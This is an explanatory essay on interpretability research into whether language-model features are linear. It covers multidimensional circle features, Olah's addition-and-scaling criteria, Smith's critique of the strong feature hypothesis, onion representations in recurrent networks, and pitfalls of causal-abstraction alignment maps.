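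The best-known paper on circles met this objection soon after it appeared. Engels and colleagues first published it as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* and later renamed it *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. According to a footnote in the renamed version, the earlier one had started a discussion about the difference between non-linear and multidimensional features. The researchers agree that their circles are linear in one sense, because each lies in a flat subspace with few dimensions. They call the circles non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. The footnote does not directly say that the discussion led to the new title, but "One-Dimensionally" makes the same distinction.

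The renamed version splits the hypothesis into two parts: all representations lie along one-dimensional lines, and each activation is a sparse sum of these representations. Engels and colleagues dispute only the first part. They extend the second to what they call the multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis:

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

Each f is a short list of numbers, such as a weekday's two coordinates on its circle, and each V is a matrix that maps the list into a flat subspace of activation space. The subspaces are almost perpendicular, so unit vectors from different subspaces have dot products close to zero. As in ordinary superposition, there are far more features than dimensions, and only a few features are active at once. Each feature must also be irreducible.

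We can always write a two-dimensional feature as two one-dimensional ones, so any activations that fit the new hypothesis also fit the old one. Engels and colleagues note this and call their version stricter. The circles therefore contradict the assumption that each direction is a separate concept, but not the claim that activations are sums of directions.

### Adding and scaling

Chris Olah responded to Engels and colleagues in July 2024, in a note for Anthropic. He proposed calling a representation linear if it has two properties, however many dimensions its features have:

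- **Composition as addition:** when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their contributions.
- **Intensity as scaling:** when a feature becomes stronger, its contribution keeps its direction and grows in length.

Olah considers these properties much more important than whether features are one-dimensional. He expects most interpretability methods to need little change if some features have several dimensions. But if activations aren't sums of features, he says "it's back to the drawing board", and researchers would have to rethink how to interpret a network's weights. Multiplying by the weights is a linear operation, so researchers can study what the weights do to one feature at a time, but only if the features add together.

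The two properties, addition and scaling, also restrict which curves a network can use. Addition works if a feature's curve is almost perpendicular to other features, though it can also work without this. Scaling requires every point on the curve to define a ray from the origin. Moving outwards along a ray strengthens the concept, and moving to another ray changes its value. A circle of weekdays then becomes a cone, which is close to the shape Engels and colleagues saw in GPT-2.

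Modell and colleagues start from a similar multidimensional version. In their theory, each value z of a concept has its own vector v(z) of length 1. A concept present with strength ρ contributes ρ × v(z), and the activation is the sum of all the concepts' contributions. Only ρ varies in the one-dimensional version, while in the multidimensional version v also moves along a curve as z changes. For weekdays, z is the day, v(z) is its point on the circle, and ρ is how strongly the text involves a day of the week.

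This account is consistent with most of the older evidence for linear representations, because probing for Monday or steering towards it requires only Monday's ray, which is a straight direction. Olah describes a multidimensional feature as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of which is special.

But if every ray is a one-dimensional feature, we need a reason to call the whole collection one feature. Olah suggests continuity. If a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a single continuous feature. Gupta and colleagues later ran a similar test and found seven rays with nothing meaningful between them. By Olah's criterion, the circle formed by the days of the week looks more like seven one-dimensional features that share a plane. Colours and temperatures are better candidates for a single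 continuous feature.

Olah also considered a third requirement, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity with little noise. Curves make this difficult because neighbouring points have rays that point in nearly the same direction, so a probe for one value also responds to its neighbours. He left this requirement out because he was unsure how to define it, and he was not confident that any of his definitions would last.

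### What the broader version leaves out

Redescribing a curve with more directions can discard information that the model uses. Suppose a researcher describes Claude's 150 character counts with 150 separate directions. The list includes all the points on the curve but not their order or the distances between them, and Claude's boundary heads depend on both. These heads use a single rotation to line up each count with a slightly larger line width. The rotation works for all counts only because the count and width curves have similar shapes and neighbouring counts lie close together. From the list alone, these alignments would look like coincidences.

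A description with six coordinates avoids this problem because it preserves all the distances. The rotation is also a linear operation on those coordinates. So the boundary heads are evidence against the claim that each concept has a single direction, but they fit the multidimensional version of the hypothesis well.

A researcher who knew only the flat subspace spanned by the activations for the days could not predict the jumps in Llama's answers on the straight path from Monday to Thursday, because the whole path lies in that subspace. The researcher would also have to know the shape of the curve.

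A more general worry is that a hypothesis that allows any number of directions excludes nothing. In an activation space with 4,096 dimensions, every possible activation is a weighted sum of 4,096 perpendicular directions, so a circle, a knot and a random scatter of points would all count as linear. The interpretability researcher Lewis Smith wrote that one might express circles in terms of single directions "by adding a lot of epicycles". Epicycles were the extra circles that astronomers added to make an Earth-centred model of the planets fit observations.

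The version from Engels and colleagues avoids this because it limits each feature to a few dimensions, requires subspaces to be almost perpendicular, and lets only a few features be active at once. Activations could fail to meet any of these conditions. The bell curves of Sarfati and colleagues show what such a failure might look like. The combined effect of the mean and the standard deviation on Llama's activation is not the sum of their separate effects. If the two are separate features, this violates composition as addition, but a defender can reply that they form one two-dimensional feature, which removes the violation. The reply may be correct, since a model could well represent a bell curve as a single object. It would be more convincing if researchers decided what counts as one feature, and how many dimensions it may have, before they looked at the activations.

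### Knowledge without a stored feature

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions. He doubts that they represent everything this way, and that a large enough list of directions would fully describe a network. These doubts are his main objection to the strong hypothesis, and they have little to do with curves.

He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett between explicit and tacit representation. A spreadsheet cell represents a number explicitly, because one identifiable part of the system stands for it. A system represents something tacitly if it behaves appropriately without any such part. If we say that a chess player chooses a move by consulting a mental picture of the board, we still have to explain how the player chooses a move from the picture, which is nearly the same problem. Adding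 a second picture would not help, so the explanation must eventually end in a process that produces the right move without consulting another picture.

Smith's clearest example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through future moves. If the program chooses move A over move B because a search 200 moves deep gave A a better expected result, its final choice is explicit, but the reasons may not be stored anywhere except in the system as a whole. The same could be true of an AI system's goals. Some researchers have proposed making AI safer by listing all of a model's features and checking each one, but this would miss a goal that the model pursues but doesn't explicitly represent.

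A longer list of features may also explain less. Smith imagines a model that represents colored shapes with three directions for color and three for shape. A sufficiently large sparse autoencoder might instead learn nine directions, one for each combination. It would have more features than the model but obscure the simple rule that generates the combinations.

The chess argument shows that a network can't do everything by storing features, because something has to process them. This is compatible with the strong hypothesis, which is only about what a network represents. The argument is a stronger objection to the further claim that a complete list of features would be a complete explanation. It applies equally to curves, because a circle of weekdays is as explicit a representation as a line.

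Smith later reviewed his own essay and wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong in the title. He thought the problem of infinite regress had probably always ruled out versions in which each direction has a single human meaning. He found it easier to defend the view that directions are the network's main internal format, whatever they mean, though he remained sceptical. He also observed that many researchers had moved away from the strong hypothesis and now used sparse autoencoders to explore models without expecting to find the models' true variables.

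### Storing the order of a list by size

Recurrent networks are a harder case for the hypothesis. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained networks to read up to nine random tokens and repeat them in order. The networks used gated recurrent units, the component that carried information between frames in the mountain car network. Each token was one of 30, and at the end of the input the network had to hold the whole sequence in a single state of 48 to 1,024 numbers. The smallest network repeated 95% of sequences perfectly, and networks with states of at least 128 numbers repeated all of them.

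The researchers first looked for a separate flat subspace for each position in the sequence. They trained a rotation of the state and assigned the rotated dimensions to positions. They then replaced the values in one position's dimensions, such as the third token's, with values from another sequence. If those dimensions held the third token, the network should repeat the original sequence with only that token changed. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Neither method worked on the smallest networks (first two rows of the table).

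| Assumed form of storage | 48 numbers | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each neighbouring pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| A size for each position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The last row tests a different idea, in which a token keeps the same direction wherever it occurs and its size shows its position. Suppose the tokens A, B and C have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the three positions have the sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence C, A, B then gives

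(−1, 0) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (0, 1) = (−0.9, 0.01)

This state is closest in direction to C, so the network outputs C first. It then receives C as its next input and subtracts (−1, 0), leaving (0.1, 0.01). A is now closest, so the network outputs A and subtracts (0.1, 0). That leaves (0, 0.01), so it outputs B. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations, because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

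No linear probe can isolate the second token in such a state, because any weights it uses give the first token ten times as much influence as the second. On the networks with 64 numbers, a small non-linear probe also failed to read the whole sequence at once, but a probe that removed one token at a time was 98% accurate.

Adding directions can accommodate a circle but not an onion. An onion's state is still a sum, and would even count as a linear representation in the sense of Garg and colleagues, with "A in second place" as a feature that adds the fixed vector (0.1, 0). But "A in first place" adds (1, 0), which has the same direction, so neither feature has a direction of its own. The positions share one subspace instead of having almost perpendicular ones. Olah's second property also fails, because a larger contribution from A means that A comes earlier, not that the state contains more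 of A.

The evidence has two weaknesses. The method in the last row also succeeds on the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't show that a network stores order by size. Csordás and colleagues think the method can imitate what the larger networks do. The method also fits a separate scale for each number in the state, so it doesn't require each token to keep exactly the same direction, as the simple picture does.

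The case for onions in the smallest networks is still good because other evidence supports it. The linear methods fail there, and fixing the main scaling parameters lowers accuracy to 21% in networks whose state has 64 numbers. In a network of that size, the gates, which control how much new input enters the state, also close gradually and all together. In the largest network, different gates close sharply at different times, which reserves some dimensions for each position.

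Lack of space only partly explains the onion. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, and the onion needs only 30 directions to store them. But equally small networks that did not receive their own outputs as inputs stored the positions in separate subspaces. The onion seems to require both a small state and a way to remove each token after the network repeats it.

### Do transformers do the same?

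Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. They suspect that onions could also appear in transformers, because a language model has to fit an enormous number of features into relatively few dimensions. But onions are less necessary in a transformer, because its attention heads can access earlier tokens directly and it does not have to compress a whole list into one vector. An onion's contents can also be read only in a fixed order, which makes it unsuitable as a general memory.

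As of August 2025, researchers knew of no variable that a pretrained language model stores non-linearly and uses causally, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). Geiger had also worked on the onion paper, so he knew what such a case would look like. The claim may no longer be true, but the circles and helices in language models don't contradict it if we count anything in a small flat subspace as linear.

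The lack of examples of nonlinear representations in transformers is weak evidence that none exist, because most methods can find only linear ones. Csordás and colleagues discovered onion representations after their linear searches had failed on networks that clearly solved the task. A researcher whose linear search for a variable fails in a large language model could easily conclude that the model does not represent it.

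### When a method can find anything

A sufficiently flexible search for non-linear representations will find them everywhere. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) studies this problem for causal abstraction, a common way to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers choose a variable in the algorithm, convert the network's activation into new coordinates with a function called an alignment map, and look for the part that holds the variable. They then copy that part from one run of the network into another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most researchers allow only linear alignment maps, usually rotations.

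Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, practically any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that each output has an activation that produces it. A map this flexible can act like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer, and return an activation that makes the network produce that answer, so the test succeeds because of the map's own computation.

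The researchers also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. Their language task introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and breaks off after "Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is Juana. The proposed algorithm uses a single variable to record the order of the names. With a non-linear map, they could make this algorithm fit Pythia models with random weights perfectly, although an untrained model can't do the task. The largest of these models, with 410 million parameters, learned the task only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map fit it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, while how well linear maps fit roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

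Because of this last result, Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis for the task, but they say they can't justify the preference formally. The non-linear maps also failed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training data. A map that only works on familiar names has probably memorised them, so testing on new cases rules out at least some false discoveries.

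Linear maps are safer but can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in which one direction separates male from female subjects and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. The gender direction has no effect on the verb. Suppose "The man next to the counter" has the coordinates (−3, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" has (3, −1). The first coordinate gives the gender, and a negative second coordinate makes the verb singular.

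A researcher now copies the reading along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) from the woman's sentence to the man's. This adds (3, 3) to the man's activation and produces (0, 2). The second coordinate is now positive, so the model continues with "are" instead of "is". The diagonal direction has connected two unrelated parts of the activation, which makes gender falsely appear to control the verb. The researchers found such false features in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

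### Does fitting a curve avoid this problem?

The curves that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to Llama are much less flexible than these alignment maps. They drew each curve through averages of naturally occurring activations, without adjusting it to produce the desired outputs, and then tested how the model responded to points on the curve. In an untrained network, they could still draw a curve through the averages for the seven days, but moving along it would not make the network answer "Tuesday". The test can therefore fail, unlike a search with an unrestricted map.

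But the method does not remove the problem entirely. It relies on the researchers' labels, and a curve that can bend enough will pass through a set of points in any order. At a late layer, the average activation for Tuesday will usually make the model answer "Tuesday", whatever curve we draw through it. Points between the averages, or at values the researchers left out when they fitted the curve, are more informative.

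Methods that use the model's outputs during fitting give researchers more freedom to create the result they are looking for. This applies to the reverse test, in which Wurgaft and colleagues adjusted activations to match chosen outputs, and to the coordinates that Oozeer and colleagues trained a network to learn. Using only natural activations doesn't rule out parasite features either, because the gender and number directions in that example both vary in ordinary text.

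The best protection so far is to test a representation on a task that wasn't used to find it. Feucht and colleagues did this when they moved the results of plain sums into questions about months. A map that had only memorised the sums would probably fail this test.

### Which parts of the hypothesis survive?

| Claim | Evidence in favour | Evidence against | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A linear probe can read the concept. | Probes recover character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the position of the car. | One direction cannot put a closed loop in order. Linear probes fail on the onions of Csordás and colleagues. | Yes, for many concepts in transformers, if the probe may use several directions. |
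| (b) Moving along a direction changes the concept. | Straight pushes change sentiment, truthfulness and refusal. | Llama skips values on the way from one day or age to another. Some behaviours resist steering. | Often, if only the end result matters. It is unreliable for passing through the values in between. |
| (c) One direction, with intensity as magnitude, is the whole representation. | Each weekday has its own spoke. Sentiment may have a single direction, but comparing two extremes cannot reveal a curve. | Numbers and character counts lie on curves that need several dimensions, and models use those dimensions. | No, as a general claim. It may hold for some concepts. |
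| (d) Every activation is a sparse sum of such directions. | Sparse autoencoders rebuild most of the variance in activations from a few directions. | Reconstructions make models worse at predicting text. The effects of a new mean and a new standard deviation do not add up. | Only as an approximation. Sums of small flat subspaces can include circles, but not onions. |
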